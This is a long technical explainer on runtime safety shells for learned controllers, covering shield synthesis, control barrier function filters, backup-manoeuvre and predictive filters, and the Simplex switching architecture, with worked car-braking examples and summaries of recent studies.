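Engineers supply a formal safety rule and a model, and a program computes the shield from them, a process called synthesis.

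The program starts by turning the rule into an automaton, a simple machine whose state records the parts of the past that are relevant to the rule. The earlier rule that a car near the obstacle must brake at once or within two steps needs four states: nothing outstanding, one step without braking, two steps without braking, and violated. Braking leads back to "nothing outstanding" unless the car has already violated the rule. A rule never to hit the obstacle needs only two states, intact and crashed.

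The program also needs a model of how the plant and its surroundings can respond to each action. For example, a coarse version of the car moves in one-second steps at 0, 8 or 16 m/s and can either coast or brake, which reduces its speed by 8 m/s. In one second, it covers 12 metres when braking from 16 m/s and 4 metres when braking from 8 m/s. Coasting at those speeds covers 16 and 8 metres respectively. To allow for slopes and other disturbances, a moving car in the model can cover up to 4 metres more than this in any second.

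The rule and the model define a two-player game. In each turn, one player picks the action and the other, the environment, picks the extra distance. The environment wins if the car ever hits the obstacle. Because the game treats the environment as an opponent, the result holds for every response in the model.

The program then looks for the winning region, the set of states from which the player who picks the actions can avoid a collision forever. It begins with all states in which the car hasn't hit anything, and removes every state that has no action certain to keep the car among those that remain. It repeats this until nothing more drops out:

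$$S_{k+1} = \{\,x \in S_k : f(x,u) \subseteq S_k \text{ for some action } u\,\}$$

Here f(x, u) is the set of states that can follow x under action u, one for each choice the environment has. At 16 m/s, the first round removes distances under 16 metres, because even a braking car might cover that much in the next second. The second round removes distances under 24 metres, because the car will then be moving at 8 m/s and might need another 8 metres. The third round removes nothing, so the calculation is finished.

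What remains is to list, for each winning state, the actions that are certain to keep the car in the region:

| Speed | No safe action | Only braking permitted | Braking or coasting permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 m/s | Under 24 m | From 24 m to just under 44 m | 44 m or more |
| 8 m/s | Under 8 m | From 8 m to just under 20 m | 20 m or more |

The winning region is the safe set of this coarse model. The formula v²/16 gives only 16 metres at 16 m/s, and the other 8 metres allow for two seconds of unfavourable outcomes.

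The calculation uses no information about the learned controller. In Wu and colleagues' version of the game, the opponent also picks the controller's outputs, so the guarantee holds even if the controller always makes the worst possible choice.

### Listing safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can use such a table before or after the controller chooses an action. A shield that acts beforehand gives the controller a list of safe actions, which at 16 m/s and 30 metres contains only braking. The controller can then choose the safe action it ranks highest, but engineers have to build the controller to accept a list. A shield that acts afterwards replaces any proposed action that isn't on the list. It can treat the controller as a black box, but it has to choose the replacement itself.

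The terms "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding" usually refer to when the shield is in use, although they sound like the distinction above. Corsi et al. and Anand et al. call it pre-shielding when the shield is active during training, and post-shielding when engineers add it to a finished controller. Shielded training prevents accidents while the controller is learning, but Anand et al. warn that it ties the controller to the shield, so any change to the system or the rule requires recomputing the shielded controller.

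### Minimal interference

To limit unneeded interventions, designers want minimal interference, which Corsi and colleagues define by asking whether each intervention was necessary. It was necessary if the controller's command, combined with some disturbance in the model, could have taken the system out of the winning region. With C*(x) for the set of permitted actions in state x, every such shield has the form

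$$\text{shield}(x,u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u \in C^*(x) \\ \text{some } u' \in C^*(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This definition limits when the shield intervenes but not how much it changes the action. At 27 metres, replacing +3 with either 0 or −8 counts as minimal, because the shield had to block +3 anyway. Wu and colleagues also want the change itself to be small. When signals are either true or false, they choose the correction that flips the fewest.

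Minimal interference has a drawback when a controller keeps making the same mistake. If the car's controller commands +3 in every step, a minimally interfering shield lets it accelerate until almost no spare distance is left and only then brakes hard. This is safe if the model is exact, but it leaves little margin for model error.

### From true-or-false signals to real numbers

Wu and colleagues credit Roderick Bloem and others with introducing the shield, along with a synthesis algorithm, in 2015. The shield handled Boolean signals. The algorithm kept corrections small as long as errors were at least a certain number of steps apart. If a second error came sooner, the shield entered a fail-safe state. A 2016 refinement also kept corrections small during bursts of errors, which are common in learned controllers. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and others applied shields to reinforcement learning.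 One of their test problems is a water tank. When its level falls below 4, the outflow must be zero and the inflow between 1 and 2 for the next three time units.

Real-valued signals cause a problem for such shields. Suppose a rule for the car mentions two conditions, u < 0 and u < −5. A shield that receives only two true-or-false signals might correct the first to false and the second to true, which is impossible because any number below −5 is also below 0. Wu and colleagues avoid this by finding all impossible combinations before the program solves the game. They forbid the shield to output these combinations and let it ignore inputs that could never occur.

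The shield must then choose a specific value. If the rule only requires a signal to stay between −0.2 and +0.2, both −0.19 and 0 satisfy it, but a sudden jump could disrupt the rest of the system. The method therefore predicts the value from the signal's recent history and checks the prediction against the rule. If the prediction breaks the rule, the method calculates a permitted value as close as possible to the recent average.

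Synthesizing the shields took between 0.08 and 1.15 seconds on problems from seven applications, including cruise control, drones and blood glucose. The shields then ran in less than a microsecond when there was nothing to correct and less than half a millisecond when there was, which is under 0.5% of the car's 0.1-second step. In one simulation, two cars approached a junction where the protected car was supposed to stop. The researchers introduced an error that told it to accelerate, which would have caused a collision, and the shield kept it stationary until the other car had passed.

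The protected car was travelling at only 2 m/s, a speed at which stopping is easy. Synthesis is fast here partly because it starts from a short rule and needs no model of the controlled system. Unless engineers add physical constraints, the shield might command a stop that no brakes could achieve.

### Accepting a small probability of violation

If a disturbance has no upper limit, such as the random noise in many engineering models, no action is certain to be safe. Zhong and colleagues therefore let the designer set a tolerable probability η of breaking the rule during a run. Their Safe-visor design combines a safety advisor, which holds the table of safe actions, with a supervisor, which accepts or rejects each of the controller's commands.

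For each command, the supervisor estimates the total probability of a violation over the whole run, on the assumption that it accepts this command and the advisor takes over afterwards. Leaving out a correction for the difference between the real system and its grid model, the estimate is

$$E = 1 - (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_k)(1 - V)$$

where p_i is the probability, as it stood just beforehand, that step i would go safely, and V is the probability of a violation from now on. The supervisor accepts the command if E is at most η.

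Risk accepted at earlier steps therefore reduces how much the supervisor can accept later. Suppose η is 1% and the supervisor has already accepted three steps that each carried a 0.2% risk. It will accept a command with V = 0.3%, which brings the total to 0.9%, but reject one with V = 0.5%, which brings it to 1.1%. At the start of the run, it would have accepted either command.

Zhong and colleagues tested the design in 100,000 simulated runs of each of two systems. In the first, a car had to close up to the car in front and hold its distance, with η set to 10%. Its controller picked commands at random. The controller alone satisfied the rule in 55.87% of runs. With the supervisor, which accepted only 27.27% of the controller's commands, the system met the 90% target.

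The other, more realistic test used a controller trained by reinforcement learning to regulate the speed of an electric motor for seven minutes, with η at 0.1%. The controller broke the rule in every run without protection and in none with Safe-visor, whose supervisor accepted 84.73% of its commands. Each check took about 0.38 milliseconds, and the motor needed a new command every 20 milliseconds.

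An acceptance rate of 85% still means about 3,200 replaced commands in each seven-minute run. The advisor alone also followed the rule every time, so the learned controller is worth including only if it performs its task better than the advisor does. The acceptance rate measures that only indirectly.

### Rules that change while the system runs

An ordinary shield enforces one fixed rule, but when a robot explores an unknown building, each obstacle it discovers changes the rule. Computing a new shield every time may take too long. Preparing a shield in advance for every possible arrangement of obstacles is infeasible, because a field of view with 400 cells, each free or blocked, has 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

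Corsi and colleagues compute one shield per cell in advance, 400 in all. When the robot sees which cells are blocked, it combines the corresponding shields and keeps only the actions that all of them permit. This can leave dead ends, which are states with no permitted action, for example when one shield permits only a left turn and another only a right turn. The program therefore removes these states, then any states that become dead ends as a result, and so on.

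The researchers also surround the visible area with an imaginary fence, so that every permitted action keeps the robot on ground it has already seen. If the new shield has no safe action for the robot's current position, the robot keeps using the old shield, which remains valid as long as the obstacles don't move.

In simulations with a learned controller, preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes on a personal computer, depending on how fine the grid was. Updating the shield then took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than starting from scratch. The robot never hit an obstacle, as the method guarantees. But it takes a new command every 0.1 seconds, so an update lasting several seconds would be too slow to repeat at every step.

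The robot also sometimes got stuck, which is a known problem with shields because staying still satisfies any rule against collisions. Anand and colleagues' shields can also enforce liveness rules, such as "keep returning to the charging station", by raising the probability of actions that lead towards the goal. An operator can adjust a parameter to strengthen this effect, for example when the battery is low. The shields can also adapt when an actuator fails. The demonstration used a robot on a small grid, which is much simpler than a vehicle in traffic.

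### Large state spaces and wrong models

A shield that relies on a grid must treat every point in a cell alike. With cells of 1 metre by 1 m/s, a car travelling at 20 m/s with 27 metres left to stop shares a cell with one travelling at almost 21 m/s, which would need 27.6 metres. The shield has to treat the whole cell as unsafe, although the slower car could stop with 2 metres to spare. Smaller cells rule out fewer safe states but require more computation. For their pair of cars, Zhong and colleagues calculated that a model with all three state variables would have a million cells and take up about 150,000 gigabytes. They simplified it to one variable and 101 cells, which took 1.6 megabytes. This kind of simplification works only if a simpler model approximates the system accurately enough.

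A shield's safety guarantee also depends on how accurately its game models the environment. In the coarse game above, braking from 16 m/s at 24 metres is safe because the car covers at most 4 extra metres a second. If the true figure is 6, the car needs up to 28 metres and hits the obstacle. A cautious designer can allow the environment a wider range of behaviour, but this shrinks the winning region. If the model allows a pedestrian to appear directly in front of the bumper at any moment, the only winning strategy is to remain stationary.

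### When conditions change after the check

The last weakness is the delay between checking a command and carrying it out. If the car's shell checks a command at 27 metres and the command takes effect 0.05 seconds later, the car is by then at 26 metres, where coasting is no longer safe. The shell can correct for this by checking the command against the car's predicted position, but it can't predict that a person is about to press a button.

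*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in factories. In its example, a planner based on a language model decides to restart a conveyor belt. The decision takes about a second and may then wait for someone to confirm it. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command is still well formed, but it is now dangerous. A shield would block it only if the shield's rule included the state of the line and the shield read that state again just before releasing the command.

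Even a second reading can miss a change if the shield reads a copy of the state, because any copy lags slightly behind the original in the belt's own controller. In tests on emulated and physical equipment, such checks missed pauses that came from a few milliseconds to more than 100 milliseconds after the command was submitted. Only a check inside the belt controller's own cycle, which ran every 10 milliseconds, caught them.

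A check of the current state also misses a pause that the operator has already ended. The line is running again, but the restart command was issued before the pause. D'Agati and colleagues solved this with a version number that increases whenever the state changes, and the system rejects any command based on an old version. In one test with 250 such commands, checks without version numbers released all of them, and checks with version numbers released none.

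Version numbers can also block good commands. If the number goes up with every sensor reading in the factory, and readings arrive at random, averaging 100 a second, a command that waits 5 milliseconds has a 39% chance of being refused even if nothing relevant to it has changed. The remedy is to raise the number only when something the command depends on changes.

Stop commands need different treatment, because delaying or refusing one could itself cause harm. D'Agati and colleagues let them through without a second check and cancel earlier commands to the same machine that are still waiting. The system released a restart after the stop in 483 of 660 trials without the cancellation, and in none with it.

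## Correcting a command by the smallest safe change

At each control step, a safety filter finds the command that keeps the plant in the safe set with the smallest change to the learned controller's command. If the controller commands full throttle but light braking would be enough to keep the car safe, the car brakes lightly. A filter can start correcting while the plant is still well inside the safe set and correct more strongly as the danger gets closer, unlike a shield that acts only on forbidden commands.

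### The barrier condition

Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h calculated from the plant's state. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. For the car, h is the spare distance, d − v²/16, and the filter must keep h from falling below zero.

The filter could require h to stop shrinking once it reaches zero. Hobbs and colleagues consider this impractical, because the boundary has no thickness and a computer that checks ten times a second would nearly always step across it. Requiring h never to shrink at all would be safe, but the car would have to brake fully even with 200 metres of clear road. The usual solution lets h shrink, but more slowly the smaller it gets:

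$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

The designer chooses γ, a positive number in units of "per second". With γ = 1 and 10 metres to spare, the spare distance may shrink by at most 10 metres per second. With 1 metre to spare, it may shrink by only 1 metre per second. It can then fall no faster than h(0)e^(−γt), which gets ever closer to zero without reaching it. (The theory also allows other increasing functions of h in place of γh. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the linear form shown here.)

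Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{-8 \le u \le 3} (u - u_{\text{des}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared quantity to minimise and limits that are linear in u.

Hobbs and colleagues call h a control barrier function only if there is always an available command that satisfies the condition. Distance alone, h = d, doesn't qualify. The condition becomes −v ≥ −γd, which doesn't contain u, so the filter can't satisfy it by changing the command. With h = d − v²/20 the condition does contain u, but this function is based on braking at 10 m/s². On its boundary the condition requires u ≤ −10, which is more than the brakes can deliver.

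### The braking example in full

The spare distance changes at the rate −v(1 + u/8), so the condition for the car is

$$-v\left(1 + \frac{u}{8}\right) \ge -\gamma h \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u \le -8 + \frac{8\gamma h}{v}$$

At 35 metres and 20 m/s, the car has 10 metres to spare. With γ = 1, the highest permitted command is −8 + 8 × 10/20 = −4 m/s². With γ = 2, it is −8 + 8 × 2 × 10/20 = 0, so the car may coast. The filter therefore changes a command of +3 m/s² to −4 or 0, and leaves a command of −5 m/s² unchanged in both cases.

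The whole optimisation comes down to taking the smaller of two numbers, u_des and −8 + 8γh/v. In effect, the filter is a clamp with an upper limit that moves with distance and speed. At 20 m/s, γ changes that limit as follows:

| γ (per second) | Filter reduces full throttle below | Filter refuses coasting below | Highest command at 35 m | Highest command at 27 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 m | 65 m | −6 | −7.6 |
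| 1 | 52.5 m | 45 m | −4 | −7.2 |
| 2 | 39 m | 35 m | 0 | −6.4 |
| 10 | 28 m | 27 m | +3 | 0 |

The filter acts later and more abruptly as γ increases. If the controller is stuck at full throttle from 35 metres, then with γ = 1 braking starts at 4 m/s², reaches 6 after one second and peaks at about 6.7. With γ = 2, the car coasts at first, but braking reaches 6.6 m/s² after one second and peaks at about 7.8.

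The condition assumes that the command can change continuously, but the car holds each command for 0.1 seconds, which limits how large γ can be. With γ = 20 and 1 metre to spare, the formula permits coasting at 20 m/s. Coasting for one step uses up 2 metres, so the car leaves the safe set. For this car, γ should therefore stay below about 10, which is one divided by the step length in seconds.

The drawback of a small γ is that the filter corrects safe commands earlier. The competent controller from the section on alerts brakes at 3 m/s² from 67 metres and would stop safely without the filter. With γ = 1, the filter doesn't change its commands until the car is 6 metres from the obstacle and has slowed to 6 m/s. With γ = 0.5, the filter starts braking harder at 24 metres. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* points out that a larger safe set can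 make a filter less cautious, but that how often the filter intervenes also depends on the barrier's parameters and the filter's design.

### Several commands at once

Most machines take more than one command, and the filter then needs a solver. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) note that standard solvers can be too slow when a machine needs new commands at very high frequencies. They derive an explicit formula for the solution, which differs from one region to another. Their filter detects when the region changes and evaluates the current formula in between.

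When the shell corrects several commands at once, the designer must also define "closest". Steering and braking are measured in different units, so the designer has to weight a degree of steering against 1 m/s² of braking, and the weights influence whether the car swerves or brakes.

The closest safe command can also leave the system stuck. If the controller commands a car to drive straight ahead and a wide obstacle blocks the way, the closest safe command may be to stop, and the car then stays there. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) cites work on such unwanted resting points, which the filter itself creates.

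Conditions can also conflict. If the obstacle ahead requires u ≤ −4 and the car close behind requires u ≥ −3, no command satisfies both, although each condition alone is easy to meet.

### Simulating a backup manoeuvre

Finding h is the hardest part. For the car it takes a few lines of algebra, but for an aircraft it can be infeasible. Engineers often know a manoeuvre that would return the machine to safety, though, so another kind of filter simulates that manoeuvre instead of evaluating a formula.

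In the car example, the filter simulates the controller's command for one step, followed by full braking until the car stops. If the car starts 35 metres from the obstacle, one step of full throttle leaves it 33 metres away at 20.3 m/s. It then stops with 7.2 metres to spare, so the filter accepts the command. The filter does not use the stopping-distance formula v²/16. The designer has to supply a model of the car, the braking manoeuvre, and a small set of states that stay safe once the car reaches them, such as being stationary in front of the obstacle.

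The filter classifies a state as safe only if the backup manoeuvre works from it. A backup that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop the car from 20 m/s. If the car had only 35 metres, the filter would classify its state as unsafe, although full braking would stop it with 10 metres left.

The simplest filters of this kind either accept the controller's command or replace it with the backup's. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) includes one with a fixed simulation horizon in its experiments. Hobbs and colleagues instead find the smallest change to the command by applying the barrier condition at many points along the simulated path. The filter must then also calculate how a small change in the present state would shift each point. For a plant described by n quantities, this takes n² extra numbers per point, or 64 for eight quantities.

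Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid this calculation by giving up on the smallest change. Their filter, called Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$u_{\text{act}} = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{des}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

Far from the boundary, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control. At the boundary, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. β plays a role similar to that of γ. For the car at 35 metres with β = 0.1 per metre, λ is 0.37, which changes a command of +3 to about −1. But it also changes an adequate command of −6 to −6.7, whereas a minimal filter with γ = 1 would leave it at −6.

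The researchers tested the filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, in September 2024. They believe this was the first use of a barrier-function method on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and the filter turned it away from a virtual fence even while the pilot was rolling towards the fence.

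The filter also had flaws. It became active relatively far above the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. The researchers could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more control near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some. These flights are good evidence that the method works on fast, real hardware, but weaker evidence about learned controllers, because the pilot was human.

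### Planning a safe path at every step

A predictive filter doesn't commit itself to one manoeuvre. It searches for a whole sequence of commands, u₀ to u_{N−1}, that begins as close as possible to the controller's command and ends somewhere safe:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} (u_0 - u_{\text{des}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k),\;\; x_k \in C,\;\; x_N \in C_b$$

Here F is the model, C contains the states that are currently safe, and C_b is a set in which the plant can stay safe indefinitely. The filter sends only u₀ to the plant and plans again at the next step. A predictive filter can find a path around the obstacle if one exists, which a filter that simulates straight-line braking can't do.

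The plan has to be long enough for the car to stop, which takes 2.5 seconds from 20 m/s. If every plan must end at a standstill but the horizon is only 2 seconds, the filter finds no solution, even if the nearest obstacle is 200 metres away. Longer plans need more computation, and so do choices such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, because the solver has to compare separate alternatives. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) contrasts this explicit planning with the lightweight optimisation that barrier functions need.

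In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a 50 kg spacecraft must stay at least 0.5 km from another one in both directions of the plane. The filter accepts a command if the planner can still find a safe path from the state that follows. If the planner later fails, the spacecraft can follow the most recent safe plan to its end. The planner therefore needs no guarantee and can even be a neural network, as long as a separate check verifies each plan before the filter relies on it.

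| Filter | What the designer must supply | What the shell calculates in each step | When it finds no solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | Model and a valid h | A small quadratic program | The state is outside the safe set, or conditions conflict |
| Simulated backup | Model, backup manoeuvre and safe end set | The backup's path, and its sensitivities if the change is to be minimal | The backup fails, even if another manoeuvre would work |
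| Predictive | Model, limits and safe end set | A complete plan | No safe plan fits the horizon, or the solver runs out of time |

A barrier-function filter needs no backup controller as long as its assumptions hold. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend having one, since a gust or a fault can push the plant out of the safe set. For example, when the car is 20 metres from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, h is −5 and the condition with γ = 1 requires an acceleration of −10 m/s², which is more braking than the car can produce. The solver then finds no valid command, so the designers must have decided beforehand that the car should brake fully in this case.

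### Wrong models, disturbances and slow actuators

All three designs rely on a model, and a small γ gives some protection if the model is wrong. Suppose the controller keeps coasting at 20 m/s on a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², while the filter still assumes 8 m/s². With γ = 2, the filter starts to brake at 35 metres, which is too late, and the car hits the obstacle at almost 10 m/s. With γ = 1, it starts at 45 metres, but within 1.2 seconds it commands more braking than the road allows, and the car hits at about 6 m/s. With γ = 0.5, it starts at 65 metres and never commands more than about 4.6 m/s², so the car stops in time. This protection is a by-product of early braking and is not guaranteed.

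A robust filter builds the error into the calculation. Suppose slopes and wind can change the car's acceleration by up to 1 m/s² in either direction. The car can then count on only 7 m/s² of braking, so h becomes d − v²/14 and the safe set begins at almost 29 metres instead of 25. With the worst disturbance included, the condition becomes

$$u \le -8 + \frac{7\gamma h}{v}$$

At 35 metres, the highest permitted command falls from −4 to −5.75 m/s² with γ = 1, and from 0 to −3.5 m/s² with γ = 2. The car brakes this much harder even on level, windless roads, because the limit is always set for the worst case.

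The prediction errors of filters that look ahead grow with the length of the path, as they do for early alerts. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that calculate a tube of possible paths instead of a single path and intervene if any part of the tube touches an unsafe state.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) combines a guarantee against bounded disturbances with a tuning parameter like γ. The method starts from a safe set computed by established methods and calculates h from how far the set would have to shrink before the state lay on its edge. If the plant leaves the set, the filter brings it back over time. The paper also offers a learned approximation for processors too slow to run the exact filter, but the guarantee doesn't cover the approximation.

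Actuators cause a different kind of model error. In the F-16 tests, a simple clamp kept the g-force command between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured g-force still exceeded the limits by fractions of a g because the real actuators behaved in a more complicated way than the simple lag in the model. Singletary and colleagues suggest either adding a margin to the limits or using a better actuator model. A margin is easier to add, but the pilot would lose that part of the permitted range on every flight.

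### KnowSafe and simulated insulin delivery

An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and adjusts an insulin pump every five minutes. Insulin acts slowly and the pump cannot take it back, so a correction has to begin long before the glucose level becomes dangerous. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) presents a shell for such systems that resembles a predictive filter but uses neural networks instead of a formal model.

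KnowSafe uses one network to predict the patient's glucose up to two hours ahead and another, more accurate one to predict it 30 minutes ahead. If either prediction goes below 70 or above 180 mg/dL, the shell searches for a path back to the target range that limits how fast glucose may change. A third network converts the path into insulin doses, which replace the controller's. KnowSafe therefore changes more than a minimal filter would. The learned component here is the shell, as the two controllers it protected, OpenAPS and Basal-Bolus, were conventional.

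The researchers injected faults and attacks into 17,640 simulations with 20 virtual patients. Without protection, the patient's glucose left the safe range in 6,545 of them. KnowSafe prevented this in 92.8% of those cases, compared with 50.9% for a shell made only of rules and 52.7% for one with similar networks trained without medical knowledge. The best alternative, which kept KnowSafe's prediction but skipped the path planning, prevented it in 88.5%. Most of the gain seems to come from good prediction, and the planning adds about four percentage points.

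The short-range network detected every hazard, yet 472 simulations still ended outside the safe range, 428 of them too high and 44 too low. Detecting a hazard doesn't prevent it if the response is too slow or too weak. KnowSafe intervened needlessly in 5.4% of the 11,095 harmless simulations and caused no new hazards, while another learned shell intervened in 96.9% of them and caused hazards in 21.3%.

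Prediction took 46.5 milliseconds and planning took another 54. This is negligible in a five-minute cycle, but the two together would not fit in the car's 0.1-second step. The simulations covered about 12.5 hours without meals or exercise, and the main tests assumed honest sensor readings. When the researchers also attacked the sensors and added a detector, success fell to 88.7%. The method does not guarantee that the networks will be accurate for a patient whose body changes, and Zhou and colleagues say that such changes require retraining.

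### What filters do to learned controllers

In tests on robots with learned controllers, safety filters reduced collisions but had mixed effects on how well the robots did their tasks. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) added a filter to networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Collisions fell from 65.62% of episodes to 27.27%, and task success stayed at about 62%.

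In *SAGE* (2026), learned controllers steered a team of robots that carried a load together. A barrier-function filter cut collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand steps, but task success dropped from 67.3% to 59.3%. The remaining collisions are consistent with the theory, because the filter's guarantee applies to its prediction model, not to the world itself.

One reason for the loss is that a correction can, as a rate limit can, take a robot into states absent from its controller's training. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) compared two ways of intervening on a real robot whose controller had learned from demonstrations. A barrier-function filter could push the arm off its planned path, and the controller often failed to recover. The other method only slowed the arm along the path, and its success rate was 37% higher. With braking, the robot broke no safety constraint in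 the real-world tests, which included feeding a person with a fork.

The smallest change to a command isn't always the least disruptive one. A slight push to the side can do more harm than a full stop if the controller was trained only on the straight path. However, braking along the path cannot take the robot around something that stays in the way. *Intervention-Robust VLA* instead trains the controller on demonstrations that complete the task along many paths, so that it can continue from wherever the filter puts the robot.

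Another remedy is to train the controller with the filter switched on. In *SAGE*, this raised task success to 71.0%, higher than without any filter, and reduced collisions to 0.5 per thousand steps. But the controller can come to depend on the filter. In *CBF-RL* (2025), controllers trained with a filter and no other safety incentive did much worse without it. Controllers whose reward also penalised unsafe behaviour coped better with errors in the model. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter in training and in use, so that the controller learns tactics that avoid corrections.

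### A filter that reads a description of the road

*From Refusal to Recovery*, a 2026 conference paper by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, applies the idea to controllers built on large language models. In its main test, a language model steers a simulated car left, right or straight ahead among obstacles, using only a written description, such as the distance and angle to each obstacle. The filter is a small language model trained by reinforcement learning to estimate whether an action will lead to an unavoidable crash and to supply a safer action. It replaces an unsafe action outright, without looking for the smallest change.

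When the filter's own recovery actions steered the car throughout, 77.3% of the runs reached the goal and 18.8% failed. A version given the car's true position reached the goal in 85.2% of runs and failed in 13.2%, so working from text made the filter somewhat less safe. The learned estimates also overstated the chance of recovery. The filter flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which its recovery then failed.

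In another test, the filter could only give advice to a simulated driver, itself a language model. Successful runs rose from 44.9% to 64.2% and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, with the filter giving advice in 62.1% of the steps. When the simulated driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. These results somewhat overstate the filter's performance, because the researchers supplied the correct steering action and the filter only had to put it into words.

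They also combined a conventional monitor, which predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash, with a separately trained recovery controller. Although that controller had steered well on its own, the combination hardly improved on the unprotected car. The monitor detected the danger only when the crash was one step away, which left the recovery controller no room to turn.

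## Taking over with a backup controller

When a shell takes over, a backup controller runs the machine for many control steps in a row, and the learned controller's commands no longer reach the actuators. This can save the machine even if the learned controller has failed completely, but only if the shell switches while the backup can still recover.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha published the best-known design, Simplex, in 2001. In normal operation, a high-performance but not fully verified controller runs the plant. A simpler, verified backup controller calculates its own command at every step, so a safe command is always ready. A decision module sends one of the two commands to the plant.

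Zheng and colleagues point out that the backup can do less than the learned controller. A car's learned controller might overtake, park and cross junctions, while its backup only brakes. Engineers then only have to verify the braking, the monitor and the switch. They also have to isolate the backup enough that it keeps running if the learned controller's software crashes. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, from the standards body ASTM, builds on Simplex.

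### Deriving the switching rule

The decision module can leave the learned controller in charge for another step only if the backup could still recover afterwards. For the car, the worst the controller can do in one step is accelerate at +3 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. Starting at 20 m/s, the car covers 2.0 metres in that step and reaches 20.3 m/s. It then needs 20.3²/16 = 25.8 metres to stop. Counted from its present position, the total is

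$$d_{\text{switch}} = \underbrace{20 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 3 \times 0.1^2}_{2.0} + \underbrace{\frac{(20 + 3\times 0.1)^2}{16}}_{25.8} \approx 27.8 \text{ metres}$$

The shell must therefore take over if the car is less than 27.8 metres from the obstacle. The extra 2.8 metres, compared with the 25-metre stopping distance, allow for one more bad command before the next check. (With the 0.35-second delay from the earlier example, the figure rises to about 35 metres.)

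Suppose the controller is stuck at full throttle, starting 40 metres from the obstacle. After 0.4 seconds, the car is 31.8 metres away and the rule requires 31.0, so the controller stays in charge. After 0.5 seconds, the car is 29.6 metres away and the rule requires 31.9, so the backup takes over and stops the car 0.7 metres short.

This rule doesn't depend on the controller's command, so it causes some unneeded takeovers. A controller that starts braking at a steady 6 m/s² when the obstacle is 33.5 metres away would stop just in time, but the rule still triggers a takeover about 2 metres from the obstacle, because full throttle at that point would be dangerous. The standard algorithms that Hobbs and colleagues present avoid this by testing the controller's proposed command. The worst-case rule is still useful when the shell can't read the command before it takes effect.

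### Finding the region from which the backup can recover

The recovery region contains every state from which the backup can bring the plant to safety without breaking a limit on the way. For a car that brakes fully, the region is d ≥ v²/16. Most plants have no simple formula, so engineers either calculate a region in advance or have the shell simulate the backup as the plant runs, as some safety filters do.

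One way to calculate in advance where the backup can safely take over is to find a Lyapunov function, a number that keeps falling while the backup is in control, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. The plant can't cross a contour of this function outwards, because the number would have to rise. If the whole contour lies within the permitted limits, every state inside it is safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a damped spring whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. Their contour is an ellipse covering about 69% of that square. Some of the states outside the ellipse are beyond recovery, but the backup could recover from others.

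Simulation handles changes in the surroundings better, because the shell only has to update its model instead of recalculating a whole region. Engineers can also combine the two methods by calculating a moderately large safe region in advance. The shell then only has to simulate the short time the backup controller needs to bring the system into that region, which keeps forecast errors small.

Because the estimated region is usually smaller than the real one, the backup often takes over too early. If the car's designers assume only 5 m/s² of braking, the switching distance at 20 m/s rises from 27.8 to 43 metres. The backup then takes over before the controller that would have braked from 33.5 metres can do so. The car is safe, but it spends more time under a controller that can only brake.

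Abate and colleagues reduce this loss by letting the learned controller leave the estimated region if it has a planned way back. The controller sends the shell a sequence of planned commands, and the shell simulates them. If they lead back into the region, the shell carries out the first command and stores the rest. If a later plan fails this test, the shell follows the stored commands back to the region, and the backup then keeps control permanently. In the car example, a plan to brake at 6 m/s² to a standstill would pass, since a stationary car is inside the region. But the test assumes that the car can brake at 6 m/s². If the designers chose 5 m/s² because the road might be wet, accepting the plan would remove their safety margin.

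### Handing control back

An unlatched shell returns control to the learned controller as soon as its switching rule permits, while a latched shell keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a latched shell might wait for a fixed time to pass, for the plant to reach a particular state, or for a human operator to assess the problem. Some systems require a supervised computer reset.

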